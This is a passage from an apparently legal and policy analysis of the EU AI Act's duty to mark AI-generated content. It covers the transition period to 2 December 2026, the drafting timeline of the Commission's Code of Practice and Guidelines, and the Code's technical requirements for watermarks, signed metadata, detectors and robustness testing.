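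These words also leave out, possibly by accident, systems that a company or public authority develops for its own use and never offers to anyone else. The AI Act calls this putting a system into service, and treats it separately from placing one on the market. For example, the European Commission says that an organisation that builds a chatbot in-house and uses it under its own name is a provider. Article 111(4) mentions only placing on the market, whereas Article 111(2), on high-risk systems, also mentions putting into service.

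Read literally, Article 111(4) gives no extra time to an organisation that has run its own image generator since 2025 and never supplied it to others. The Commission's answers on signing the Code described the transition as covering systems "placed on the market or put into service", but its later FAQ on Article 50 refers only to systems placed on the market. There is no obvious reason to treat the in-house system more strictly, since adding marks to it is just as difficult. But a provider that relied on the broader description would have been going against the text of the law.

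The Commission interprets "take the necessary steps" as requiring compliance, although the phrase might suggest that an effort is enough. According to its FAQ, providers of existing systems must comply from 2 December, so the marks and the detector must be working by then. The AI Act already contained almost the same wording for general-purpose AI models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for such models.

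Finally, the reference to Article 50(2) limits the extra time to marking and detection. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that systems that both talk to people and generate content benefit from the transition only for the marking requirement.

Recital 38, in the regulation's preamble, gives the purpose of the exception and describes it as "a transitional period of four months". It grants the period to providers "who have already placed their systems on the market", which could suggest that a company with one old product has until December for all its products. But a recital helps courts interpret a law and cannot change its binding text, and Article 111(4) ties the deadline to individual systems. The Commission's FAQ confirms that the grace period exists "only for AI systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026". An established company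 that launched a second generator in September therefore had to mark the new generator's output immediately, even if it was still working on marks for the old one.

### Two mistakes in the coverage

The first mistake is the three-month figure in the Council's account of the deal. Whoever wrote it may have combined Parliament's number with the agreed date, or counted only the full months of September, October and November.

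Others repeated the three-month figure. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines* (2026), an article for developers of AI products, says the grace period was cut "from 6 months to 3 months" and ends on 2 December. The error has no legal effect, because Article 111(4) sets a calendar date and the recital gives the correct number of months. At worst, a company that relied on the number instead of the date would have finished a month early.

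The second mistake is that FoxxeLabs gives 2 December as the date of enforcement without mentioning that it applies only to existing systems. This could have been expensive for a start-up planning to launch in September, which might have concluded that it had until December to add marks when it needed them at launch. Like the Commission's proposal, the final text limits the transition to existing systems. The European Commission's (2026) press release on the Guidelines repeats the limit, mentioning the December date only for systems "placed on the market before August".

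### Products launched before and after 2 August

The provider of a chatbot launched in the EU in March 2026, for example, had until 2 December to mark the chatbot's text and offer a detector. From 2 August, the provider had to make sure people knew they were talking to an AI, unless this was obvious. William Fry notes that the Commission interprets this exception narrowly. It isn't enough that most people have heard of chatbots, or that the provider calls its product an "assistant".

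A customer who used this chatbot in October would therefore have seen a notice that it was an AI but received unmarked text. Article 111(4) does not require the provider to go back and mark that text. The December deadline also applied to any pictures the chatbot could produce.

Providers should be able to prove when their systems launched. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules, advises them to determine whether they are relying on the transition and document why they are entitled to it. For a chatbot launched publicly in March, a dated announcement or a contract with an EU customer should be enough. Records matter more for a product that was in a limited trial over the summer, because its provider may have to show that the trial made the system available on the market and was not just a test.

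The provider of an image generator first offered in the EU in September 2026 gets no extra time and must mark every picture within the scope of Article 50(2) from the day of its EU launch. This applies even if the generator had already been available in the United States for two years, with millions of users. It also applies if the generator runs on another company's older model, because the deadline depends on when the provider placed the whole system on the EU market, and the model is only part of that system.

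This can put two similar products under different rules. Suppose one company launched an image generator in the EU on 20 July and a competitor launched an almost identical one on 10 August. The first company could leave its pictures unmarked for another four months, while the second would have to mark them at once. The justification for the transition is that existing systems are difficult to change. That hardly applies to a product less than two weeks old when the duty begins, but Article 111(4) applies whether or not a provider needs the time.

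The rule is less clear for a foreign provider that never offered its generator in the EU. The AI Act can still apply if people use the generator's pictures there, for instance when the provider supplies them to a European advertiser. On a literal reading, such a provider had no transition period, because it had not placed its system on the EU market before August. It would then have had less time to comply than a competitor that had been selling directly to Europeans for years. The legislators probably did not intend this, and a court might try to avoid that result, but the wording gives little basis for another reading.

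### A deepfake published in September

If an insurance company publishes an advertisement in September 2026 in which an authentic-looking, AI-generated double of a famous footballer recommends its policies, the company must label the advertisement at once. This applies even if the video generator has been on the market since 2024 and its provider does not yet have to mark the video.

The Commission's FAQ on Article 50 limits the grace period to marking and detection, so it does not cover labels. The Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is less clear. It states that providers and deployers must meet their marking and labelling duties from 2 August, then mentions an "exception" until December for systems already on the market. A deployer could easily think that the exception covers labels too.

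The Commission does not consider the insurer a deployer if it only commissions an advertising agency and takes no decisions about whether or how the agency uses AI. The agency then uses the system and would have to label the result. If the insurer had instead built the video generator for its own use, it would also be the provider. On the literal reading of Article 111(4), it would then have had to mark the video from August, because it had never placed the generator on the market.

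The case is more complicated if the agency made the video in July but the insurer first published it in September. According to the Commission's FAQ, content generated before 2 August does not need to be labelled retroactively. Its answers on signing the Code, however, exempt only content that was both generated and "already made available" before that date. William Fry reports that the Guidelines require a label on text about matters of public interest if it is published on or after 2 August, even if the text is older.

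The narrower version also makes more sense for the video. A label is due when people first see the content, and nobody outside the companies had seen this advertisement before September, so labelling it then would not be retroactive in the ordinary sense. The insurer would be unwise to rely on the broader sentence in the FAQ, especially since a label costs very little.

### The different rule for high-risk systems

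Article 111(2), which the Omnibus also amended, sets a different transition for high-risk systems already on the market. The high-risk rules apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The high-risk rules for systems that screen job applications for private employers start on 2 December 2027. If a provider first sold such a system in 2026, it can still sell that system in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Under Recital 39, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can sell further units of that type and model to new customers, as long as the design is unchanged. After a significant change, the provider must meet all the high-risk requirements.

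An older image generator has no such protection. Its provider must add marks by 2 December 2026 even if the design has not changed. The Commission calls the marking transition a "grandfathering rule", which is misleading because Article 111(4) only postpones the new rule. Grandfathering normally lets something old continue under the old rules, as Article 111(2) does.

The stricter approach suits marking. Companies had placed many generators on the EU market before August 2026, and permanently exempting them would have left much AI-generated content unmarked for years. It would also have encouraged providers to keep old systems in use. The high-risk rule creates that incentive, since a provider that improves the design of its recruitment system may lose the exemption.

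### An older service with a new model

The difference between the two transitions matters when a provider updates a generative system between August and December. Suppose a writing assistant has been on the EU market since 2024, and its provider replaces the underlying language model in October 2026 but keeps the same name, website and customers. The provider has until 2 December to mark the output if this is still the same system, but must mark it from October if the new model makes it a new system.

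Article 111(4) does not mention updates, and the Commission's FAQ repeats the rule about the date without addressing systems that change afterwards. In the closest example near the beginning of the Guidelines, a firm modifies another company's system with new training data and offers it under its own name. The Commission calls the result a new system, but that example also involves a change of provider, whereas the writing assistant has had the same provider throughout.

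The best argument for allowing the extra time is the contrast with high-risk systems. Article 111(2) makes significant design changes decisive for those systems, but Article 111(4), which covers marking, does not mention them. The legislators amended the first paragraph and added the second at the same point of the Omnibus, so a court could infer that they meant changes not to matter for marking. The AI Act also distinguishes between a model and the system built around it, so a provider can replace a model without necessarily placing a new system on the market.

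A court could also read the omission as an oversight. Article 111(2) needs a rule about design changes because its exemption would otherwise last forever, but the exemption in Article 111(4) ends after four months whatever happens, so the legislators may not have thought about updates. The court would then face the general question of when a changed product becomes a new one. The Guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market". Under the Blue Guide, a product that has undergone important changes can count as new. The AI Act has its own concept for such changes, "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, examines that concept for high-risk systems.

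The purpose of the transition also counts against the provider. The Commission wanted to help companies that had to add marks to finished systems. A company that installs a new model in October is already changing the most important part of its product and testing the result, and it could add a watermark at the same time. It therefore needs extra time less than a company that keeps its old model.

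On balance, the wording favours a provider that only replaces the model inside an existing service. The provider's case weakens as the product changes more. Fixing errors or improving the interface clearly does not create a new system. Adding video generation to a service that previously produced only text is much closer to creating a new product, even under the old name. If the provider offers the new model as a separate product alongside the old one, that product is very probably a new system and needs marks from the start.

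The two readings differ only on output from before 2 December, since both require marks after that. The difference can still matter later, because the AI Office has five years to act on an infringement by a provider it supervises. A provider that changed models in the autumn without adding marks should therefore keep a record of what it changed and why it considered the system the same. Marking from the day of the change was safer, if the new model and its supplier made that possible.

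## Whether the Code of Practice came in time

In December 2025, CCIA Europe predicted that providers would have "at best two months" between the final Code of Practice and the start of the marking duty. They had 53 days. However, the May agreement moved the deadline for existing systems, and providers had seen two drafts of the Code before the final version. Whether the guidance came soon enough depends on which deadline a provider faced and how much it could safely do based on a draft.

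### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office launched the drafting process in September 2025, thirteen months after the AI Act entered into force. It appointed six independent experts to lead two groups, one on the duties of providers and one on those of deployers. According to the European Commission, the experts held three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society, national governments and elsewhere.

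The first draft appeared on 17 December 2025. A day later, SCL's *European Commission publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the Commission considered the work on schedule to finish in June 2026. After workshops in January, the experts published a second draft on 5 March, and participants could comment on it until 30 March. The final version followed on 10 June.

The Code was on time under the Commission's plan, but the plan gave providers too little time, with less than two months before the deadline even if nothing went wrong. The duty had been law since 2024, and starting the drafting earlier would have given companies more time without changing the deadline.

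On 10 June, signing the Code did not yet give a company a recognised way to show compliance. Two weeks later, Garina (2026) noted in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, still had to assess it. The Commission issued a favourable opinion on 8 July and the Board endorsed the Code the next day, according to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by the law firm Morais Leitão. A company that waited for this confirmation before committing itself had 24 days left before the August deadline.

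### The Guidelines

The Code describes how to mark content, but providers also need to know which content the duty covers, which the Commission explains in its Guidelines. The Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May, the day after the political agreement, and took comments until 3 June. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that the draft was the first time the Commission had interpreted the whole of Article 50. The Commission published the final text on 20 July, 13 days before the duty began.

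Even then, the Guidelines did not formally apply, because the European Commission had decided that they would apply only after their formal adoption in all languages. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now offers 23 language versions but gives no separate date for the formal adoption, which very probably came after 2 August. The delay made little practical difference, since the Guidelines are not binding and anyone could read the English text in July.

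The Commission also asked companies to sign the Code by 22 July if they wanted to appear on the first list of signatories. A company that waited for the final Guidelines had two days to read about fifty pages and get a senior executive to sign. Missing the date had no legal consequence, because companies could join later.

### How many days providers had

The table shows the number of days from each document to the four dates in the negotiations: the original deadline, the date Parliament proposed, the agreed date and the date the Commission proposed.

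| Document | Published | To 2 August 2026 | To 2 November 2026 | To 2 December 2026 | To 2 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the Code | 17 December 2025 | 228 | 320 | 350 | 412 |
| Second draft of the Code | 5 March 2026 | 150 | 242 | 272 | 334 |
| Draft Guidelines | 8 May 2026 | 86 | 178 | 208 | 270 |
| Final Code | 10 June 2026 | 53 | 145 | 175 | 237 |
| Final Guidelines | 20 July 2026 | 13 | 105 | 135 | 197 |

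Fifty-three days was too little time for a provider that had done nothing before June to choose a marking technique, build it into the product, test it and open a detector to the public. The agreed date extended that to 175 days, which is enough for a company that can use an existing technique but leaves less margin for one that has to wait for a supplier.

However, providers could not be sure they would have the 175 days when the Code came out in June. The Omnibus was not yet law, so a cautious company still had to plan to comply by August.

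Neither companies that launched a new system in August nor deployers got the extra time. The companies had 53 days from the final Code, and signatories among them also had to test their marks before launch (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). These companies could, however, postpone the launch. Deployers had the same 53 days to prepare their labels, but their task was much easier, and the Commission supplied free icons for it.

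### What the drafts already contained

If the final Code had only confirmed the drafts, providers could have started months earlier without much risk. Three commitments show how closely the final Code followed the drafts.

The most important issue is the number of marks. The law firm Cooley (2025) called the first draft's approach "multilayered". In the second draft, the experts settled on two layers, secured metadata and a watermark, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The final Code keeps two layers for most content but accepts one for free-form text and certain closed products such as navigation systems, according to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A company that began adding signed metadata and watermarks to its images in March therefore did not have to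 start again in June.

Fingerprinting and logging, which both involve keeping records of a system's output, became optional in the second draft. They remain optional in the final version, where they can complement the other marks but not replace them. The Commission presented the optional elements as a change from the first draft, so a provider that began building such records in December may have done work it no longer needed by March.

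The rules on labels are the third example. The first draft separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content, and the experts removed this classification from the second. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) reports that the final Code offers deployers a choice of icons, including one for content made entirely by AI and another for content that AI has partly altered. A publisher that followed every draft would have prepared to separate the two kinds of content, dropped that plan after the second draft, and then found a similar distinction offered as an option in the final Code.

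The largest known change to the marking commitments between the drafts made them lighter. In March, Agence Europe ran the headline *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. Companies that started early therefore risked doing unnecessary work, but were less likely to end up with marks that were too weak. This weakens the industry's argument that companies could not begin before the final text.

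It does not remove the argument altogether. Garina found the final version "considerably more detailed and operational" than the first draft, and some of the detail matters a great deal to engineers. For example, the final Code asks signatories to watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. A provider cannot sensibly test a text watermark until it knows how short the texts may be. Providers could probably have started work on images from the second draft, but waiting until June was easier to defend for text.

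Even in June, providers could not learn from the final Code exactly how accurate their detectors had to be. The Code calls for low error rates, but there were no common benchmarks for measuring them. PLMJ explains that signatories must use their own tests and industry practice until the AI Office approves recognised methods.

This gap supports the industry's complaint about incomplete guidance, but it is a poor reason to delay by a few months. Nobody could promise that the benchmarks would exist by February or even August 2027. The guidance will also keep changing, since the AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years and the European Commission expects providers to adapt their marks and detectors as the state of the art develops.

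### A deadline that does not depend on the Code

The AI Act sets the date for marking, and the duty would have applied on that date even if the experts had never finished the Code. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that adds no obligations to those in the law. A provider that missed its deadline cannot use the Code's late arrival as an excuse. At most, an authority might consider the delay when setting the fine, because it must weigh all relevant circumstances.

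Recital 40 of the Omnibus attributes the later dates for the high-risk rules to delays in standards, other guidance and the appointment of national authorities, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a website's copy of the preamble. Recital 38, on marking, does not mention the Code or the Guidelines. The Commission had told member states that providers would need time after the Code was complete, but the legislators did not include that reason in the law.

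If the deadline had depended on the Code, a delay in drafting would also have delayed the duty, giving companies in the consultations a reason to prolong them. The disadvantage of a separate deadline is that providers carried the risk of late guidance, although they had no control over when the AI Office began.

### The rewritten Article 50(7)

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code on marking and labelling through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. Under the amended Article 50(7), the Commission instead assesses whether following the code is adequate to ensure compliance with Article 50(2) on marking and Article 50(4) on labelling.

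Recital 41 explains the change. The legislators wanted the Commission to adopt uniform rules of this kind only where "strictly necessary". They thought codes of practice did not need that kind of approval because their legal effect is limited. The legislators also removed the same power over codes for general-purpose AI models, and the power to impose a template for monitoring high-risk systems after launch.

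The reasoning about codes is partly circular, since one reason a code has limited legal effect is that the Commission can no longer give it general validity. But even an approved code would not have created a presumption of conformity, so providers lost less certainty than the deletion might suggest. They may also have gained some time, because the Commission took four weeks to assess the Code after publication and a formal implementing act would probably have taken longer.

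The Commission gave its opinion on the day the Omnibus was signed, nineteen days before the new Article 50(7) took effect. The timing is unlikely to matter, because the Commission did not claim that its opinion made the Code binding.

According to the Guidelines, if the Commission finds a code inadequate, it may adopt an implementing act with common rules for all the providers and deployers concerned. The favourable opinion of 8 July made this unnecessary for now.

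### What signing changes

In *Watermarking*, an article on auditing text watermarks, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) write that the Code has a "privileged practical position" even though it lacks the legal effect of a harmonised standard. It is the only framework for showing compliance that authorities recognise throughout the EU.

Signatories can expect narrower supervision, and authorities may treat the measures a signatory has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. Companies can sign the section for providers without signing the one for deployers. But a signatory that opts out of part of its section loses the benefit for that part.

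A provider that does not sign the Code must explain how its own measures satisfy Article 50. The Commission expects it to provide a gap analysis showing where those measures differ from the Code. Authorities may also request access to the provider's marks and detector to test them. National authorities assess each provider individually, so they could reach different conclusions about similar products.

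The official wording of the standard for non-signatories varies slightly, from "adequate alternative means" in the Guidelines to "equivalently adequate means" on the European Commission's overview page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Agence Europe wrote of an equivalent level of protection. Legally, non-signatories are measured against Article 50, since a voluntary code cannot bind a company that has rejected it, but in practice the gap analysis makes the Code a benchmark for non-signatories too.

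The date of the Code therefore mattered to companies that never intended to sign it. They could choose their own technique before June, but they could not finish comparing it with the Code because the Code did not yet exist.

### What the Guidelines leave out of the duty

Some companies were affected more by the Guidelines than by the Code, because the Guidelines determined whether they had anything to mark. For example, the exclusion of source code also covers database queries, configuration files, web page markup and specifications for connecting programs, so the provider of a tool that only writes code may have almost nothing to mark. If the tool also explains the code in a chat window, the explanation is presumably ordinary text and needs a mark.

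The exclusion of machine-to-machine output similarly depends on whether a person will see the result. The provider of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, need not mark the agent's requests to websites, its messages to other agents or its intermediate reasoning steps. But the provider must mark any report the agent writes for its user.

The European Commission also excludes output that AI has not really generated. A music service that selects existing songs for a playlist does not create synthetic audio, and a smart meter that records electricity use does not create synthetic text. A company need not mark data that AI extracts and organises for internal analysis, as long as the system does not summarise the data.

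The exemption for strictly technical output inside companies, such as engineering designs or maintenance instructions, is narrower. The group of professionals meant to see the output must be defined in advance, and safeguards such as restricted access must be in place against foreseeable misuse. The exemption could cover an engineering firm's internal design tool, but not a similar tool that produces pictures for the firm's sales brochure.

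The Guidelines also say that editing is no longer standard when it materially changes the meaning, style or intent of the content. A transcript of a conversation needs no mark, nor does synthetic speech that lets a disabled person express their own words. Text rewritten with a different style and structure must be marked. Cases in between have to be judged individually, which is difficult for a provider whose tool makes millions of edits a day.

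Some of this was known before July. According to Garina's account, the draft Guidelines already excluded spellchecking, grammar correction and format conversion from the duty in most cases. The maker of a simple grammar checker could therefore be fairly confident from May, 86 days before the original deadline, that it would not have to mark the tool's output.

Other companies had to wait longer to learn whether the transition period covered them. The wording of Article 111(4) leaves out systems "put into service" before August, but the Commission extends the period to them in the final Guidelines. This guidance clearly came too late for an organisation that had built an image generator for its own use, which could not read it until 13 days before the original deadline and could not be certain that a court would agree.

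### The Code's own date of 2 February 2027

One commitment in the Code has a later deadline than the marking duty itself. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection interoperable, the same date the Commission first proposed for the entire marking duty on existing systems.

The match may be left over from that proposal, which was still under negotiation when the experts wrote the second draft. It may also be a coincidence. The final Code appeared almost five weeks after the political agreement, so the experts had time to choose another date.

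Article 50(2) already requires marking solutions to be interoperable, and a voluntary code cannot postpone that requirement by setting a later date. A signatory's best defence is that the law requires interoperability only as far as it is technically feasible. Providers cannot connect their detectors until they agree on a method, and no common standard for watermark detection existed when the duty began.

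The Guidelines are slightly stricter on this point. Until a standard exists, providers may use their own detector or a shared one, but the European Commission still expects it to be interoperable with other providers' detectors. The Guidelines do not mention a grace period until February. An authority that applied them strictly could criticise a signatory in December for not having finished work that the Code gives it until February to complete. That seems unlikely, because the Commission has judged the Code adequate.

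## What the Code asks providers to build

The final text of the European Commission's Code of Practice turns Article 50(2) into four commitments. Providers that sign must mark their content, offer a detector for the marks, make both good enough to meet the law's quality requirements, and test and document their work. Signatories must take the measures the Code says they "will" take, but those they are "encouraged" to take or "may" take are voluntary, including several of the Code's most ambitious ideas.

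### Why most content needs two marks

According to the Code, no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements for most content, especially content that people can spread online. Any software that supports the same open standard can read signed metadata, and a valid signature leaves little doubt about where the metadata came from, but the metadata is easily lost. A watermark lasts longer, but its detector sometimes makes mistakes.

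Signatories must therefore use both techniques for images, audio, video and "containerised" text (text inside a structured file such as a PDF or Word document). The two techniques must meet the legal requirements together, but neither has to meet all of them alone.

The law is more flexible than the Code. The European Commission's Guidelines (2026) accept a single technique if it has all four qualities, and a non-signatory could try to prove that its watermark does. The Code lets signatories do the same "in the future", using recognised benchmarks, and accepts documented internal tests until such benchmarks exist. It is unclear whether a signatory could already drop one layer based on its own tests. An authority would probably be sceptical, since the Code assumes that no technique is good enough alone.

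For the metadata layer, the provider records in the file whether AI generated or manipulated the content, then signs and time-stamps the record. It must keep its signing key secret, because anyone who obtained the key could sign false records in the provider's name. The Code does not name a standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the criteria. C2PA is an open standard for signed records of a file's origin, developed by an industry coalition of the same name.

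Providers may add more to the record, such as the name of the system, the company behind it and the kind of edit the system made. They should not use the mark to identify the user. The European Commission explains that marking concerns how content was made, and that providers should not process information about the content's creator to mark it.

The Code permits providers to add the watermark while the model is generating the content or afterwards. According to the Guidelines, a video with sound needs marks in both the pictures and the soundtrack. This makes sense because people often reuse one without the other.

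Providers can also choose to add fingerprinting, which means storing a condensed description of each output, or logging, which means storing the output word for word. Logging suits text better. Both methods can identify content that has lost its marks, and fingerprinting works even if someone has altered the file.

Logging reduces users' privacy. The Code limits the records to outputs, with no general commitment to store prompts, and lets users control what the provider logs and for how long. This protects privacy but makes logging less effective against deception, since someone who plans to pass off a generated picture as real could presumably use that control to keep it out of the records.

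### One image from creation to re-upload

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a realistic picture of a flooded street and downloads it as a JPG. The file contains a signed record that AI made the picture, and the pixels contain a watermark. The table shows what happens as people share the picture. "Should survive" means the Code requires the provider's solution to withstand the step as far as technically feasible.

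| What happens to the picture | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint, if the provider keeps one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user downloads the original file | Present | Present | Matches |
| The user posts the file on a social network, which compresses it | Survives only if the network keeps it | Should survive | Can still match |
| Another person takes a screenshot | Lost | Should survive | Can still match |
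| That person crops the screenshot and uploads it elsewhere | Already lost | Should survive | Can still match, depending on the crop |
| Someone prints the picture and scans it | Already lost | Should survive | Can still match |
| An attacker tries to remove the marks | Easy to remove | May not survive | Can still match |

The screenshot creates a new file without the original metadata, and even a social network that preserves metadata cannot restore the lost record. The watermark is then the only mandatory layer left.

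The Code includes measures to reduce such losses earlier in the chain. If the user loads the original file into another signatory's AI editor, that provider must keep the existing metadata where feasible. Signatories must also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata, and may not sell or advertise tools meant to defeat the marks. The Code encourages but does not require signatories that run social networks or search engines to preserve metadata, and it cannot stop a non-signatory from selling a removal tool.

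An attacker may also want to add a mark rather than remove one. For example, copying a generator's watermark onto a genuine photograph of a flood could make the photograph look AI-generated. The Code therefore requires signatories to test their solutions against both copying and removal, and to measure how well the solutions detect marks that someone has tampered with to misrepresent where content came from.

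### When one mark is enough

The Code makes two exceptions. One covers closed products, such as car navigation systems, but only if their output is mainly instructive and they have effective safeguards against people capturing or exporting it. If such a product uses only metadata, its provider is also exempt from the robustness requirement.

The exception for free-form text affects far more people. Free-form text is a plain sequence of characters, such as an answer in a chat window. It cannot carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, and only if the text is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words).

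The drafters chose 200 tokens because they considered it the shortest length at which current techniques work with "at least a basic level of reliability". They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Delbianco and colleagues caution that a text of about this length may be too short for a firm verdict once somebody has edited it. The threshold therefore sets when a provider has to try, but does not guarantee a useful answer from the detector.

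The Code does not require providers to mark free-form text below the threshold, such as a 100-word product review or a short post about a candidate. This leaves a large gap, because many of the texts people read online are that short. Lowering the threshold would not close the gap unless watermarks also worked on shorter texts. A provider that wanted to cover these texts now would have to log its output voluntarily.

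The Code also leaves the boundary between free-form and containerised text unclear. Its glossary lists text in an HTML file, the format of web pages, as containerised, but gives text shown on a website as an example of free-form text. The most sensible reading is that the classification depends on the form in which the AI system delivers its output. On that reading, a writing assistant that exports a 500-word report as a Word file must add signed metadata and a watermark, while the same report in a chat window needs only the watermark. The metadata does not carry over if the user copies the text out of the Word file.

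Providers may also restrict access to the detector for free-form text if it is less reliable and could give misleading results. They must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations. An ordinary reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a long message may therefore have no way to check. Providers must lift the restriction once better detectors are the state of the art, but the Code sets no date.

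This is in tension with the Guidelines, in which the Commission says that providers must make detection available to the people who may see the content. The argument for restricting access is that a false result can harm people, such as a student whose teacher trusts it. That risk remains when the user is an expert, and schools are among the organisations that can get access. But a provider can at least explain the detector's limits to a verified user, and withdraw access if the user ignores them.

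### What the detector must do

For all other content that the public may see, the detector must be open to the public. A provider can publish a specification from which others can build a detector, release software that people run on their own devices, or offer an online service. The provider needs a detection method for every kind of mark it uses. The law requires people to receive the information no later than their first exposure to the content, but the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone opens the detector to verify the content. Providers therefore do not have to alert people who do not use the detector.

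If a provider offers its detection tools as an online service, the Code requires only that the service be accessible to users in the EU. The servers can be elsewhere, although the provider still has to follow EU rules on transferring personal data abroad. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Code with its drafts, overstates the requirement when it says that a provider must host the tools in the EU or let people run them locally.

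Providers must offer detection for free. The only exception is for systems that have fewer than one million monthly users and detectors that are expensive to run. Their providers may charge a reasonable fee to a user who submits an unusually large number of requests, but may never charge authorities, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions or civil society organisations.

The result has to be understandable to an ordinary person and show, where feasible, whether it rests on metadata, a watermark or another technique. In the example of the flooded street, a valid signature means the provider's record is intact, while a watermark alone means the picture has probably passed through other hands. If the detector finds nothing, the picture may still be artificial. Delbianco and colleagues make this point about text, where a negative result is equally compatible with a human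 writer, another company's model or a removed mark.

On request, the provider must also supply the result as a signed file. The file contains a hash (a short code computed from the submitted content), the time, and an identifier for the detector. A newspaper could use it to prove later that it checked a particular picture before publishing it. The signature proves only what the detector reported, which could be wrong.

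People may want to check confidential material, so the Code restricts what providers can do with uploads. Providers must delete the content immediately after the check and may use it for other purposes only in a few cases, such as preventing abuse or improving the service with the user's agreement. The Code also encourages providers to avoid full uploads by having the user's device send only a derivative that does not reveal what the content shows or says.

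Marks also have to remain detectable after a product changes. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must recognise content the provider marked earlier. A provider that closes down or otherwise stops offering a detector it developed itself must hand the detector to the authorities. The authorities could then still check old content, but the public could lose access to the detector.

Providers may add forensic detection, which looks for typical traces of AI generation in unmarked content. The Code makes this voluntary because its drafters did not consider such methods mature enough to meet the legal requirements. Providers that offer it may restrict the results to experts, as they may with text watermarks.

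### The required tests

The Code sets no maximum error rate, so its quality commitments mostly specify what providers must test. For effectiveness, providers must test whether people can use the detector and understand its result. The Code sets no numerical measure for this, but a provider may ask a panel of users.

Providers measure reliability by how often the detector makes mistakes on unaltered content. They must test it on their own marked output and on other content, which may include the output of other companies' systems. As far as possible, the test material must not come from the data used to develop the system. The samples must also vary in length, size and subject, since a watermark may be harder to find in a plain logo than in a detailed landscape.

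The robustness tests are much broader. For images, they cover ordinary processing such as compression, cropping, rotation and mirroring. For sound, providers must consider changes in pitch and speed, and for text, word replacement, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. The tests also cover recording a screen with a camera and using another device to record sound from a loudspeaker. Detection should still work if a user blurs the faces in a picture before submitting it.

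Providers choose which deliberate attacks to test, based on what is plausible for their content and how people distribute it. This is reasonable because a voice generator and a tool for drafting letters face different threats, but it also lets a provider choose attacks that its watermark survives. Independent experts could prevent this by trying to break the marks, but the Code makes their involvement optional.

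Signatories must run these tests before they launch a system and regularly afterwards. They must document how they comply, train the relevant staff, correct shortcomings that they or others find, and give authorities access to the marks and the detector on a reasoned request. Until the AI Office endorses common methods, the error rates an authority compares across companies may come from quite different tests.

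### Finding the right detector

The commitment on interoperability is meant to save people from having to submit a picture to one provider's detector after another. Without a common solution, a journalist who finds the cropped screenshot of the flooded street would have to do this, because the screenshot has no metadata to show which company's system made it.

From the start of the marking duty, signatories must follow established standards for metadata and publish instructions for connecting to their other detectors. For watermarks, they have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of these solutions:

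- A standard access method, through which one tool can send a query to the relevant providers' detectors and interpret their answers.
- A signpost, which is a publicly readable signal in the content that indicates which detector to use.
- A shared detector run by a group of signatories, which any other signatory can join.
- Another solution that makes the signatories' detectors work together comparably well.

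A signpost would be most convenient for the journalist, since it leads directly to the right detector. According to Freshfields, the second draft required this kind of publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video. The final version makes it one option among several. One possible objection to making it mandatory is that attackers can more easily find and imitate a signal everyone can read. The Code requires that the signpost have safeguards against misuse and not weaken the other watermarks.

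Providers can choose between solutions, so the journalist may still need more than one tool if some use signposts while others join a shared detector. The Code requires the shared detector to work with other solutions, and signatories must adopt common standards as they emerge, but the Code does not guarantee a single place to check any picture by February.

### Model suppliers, open-weight models and small firms

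Many providers build their systems on another company's model. The Code encourages, but does not require, model developers that sign it to build watermarks into their models and to offer a detector before releasing them. The European Commission notes that Article 50(2) does not directly bind companies that supply only models or only marking tools, although they may sign the provider section. If they do, the commitments apply to the model or tool they supply.

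A system builder can rely on the supplier's marks, test results and documentation, but should still test the finished product. For example, a design tool that shrinks every picture and saves it in a new format could delete the supplier's metadata and weaken the watermark.

Watermarking is harder to ensure with open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. If a separate program adds the watermark after generation, users can leave that program out. A watermark built into the parameters is harder to avoid, but the Code only encourages marking at the model level and has no separate rule for open-weight models.

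Signed metadata has a similar weakness when people run a system locally. The provider would have to supply the signing key with the software, and a user could extract it to sign false records. The Code therefore relaxes its rules on protecting keys where the circumstances make secure handling impossible. Because open-source licences normally let users modify software freely, providers of open-source systems only have to tell users in the documentation that they should keep the metadata, rather than prohibit its removal. These concessions are hard to avoid if models are to remain open, but they make the Code least effective against technically skilled people who intend to deceive.

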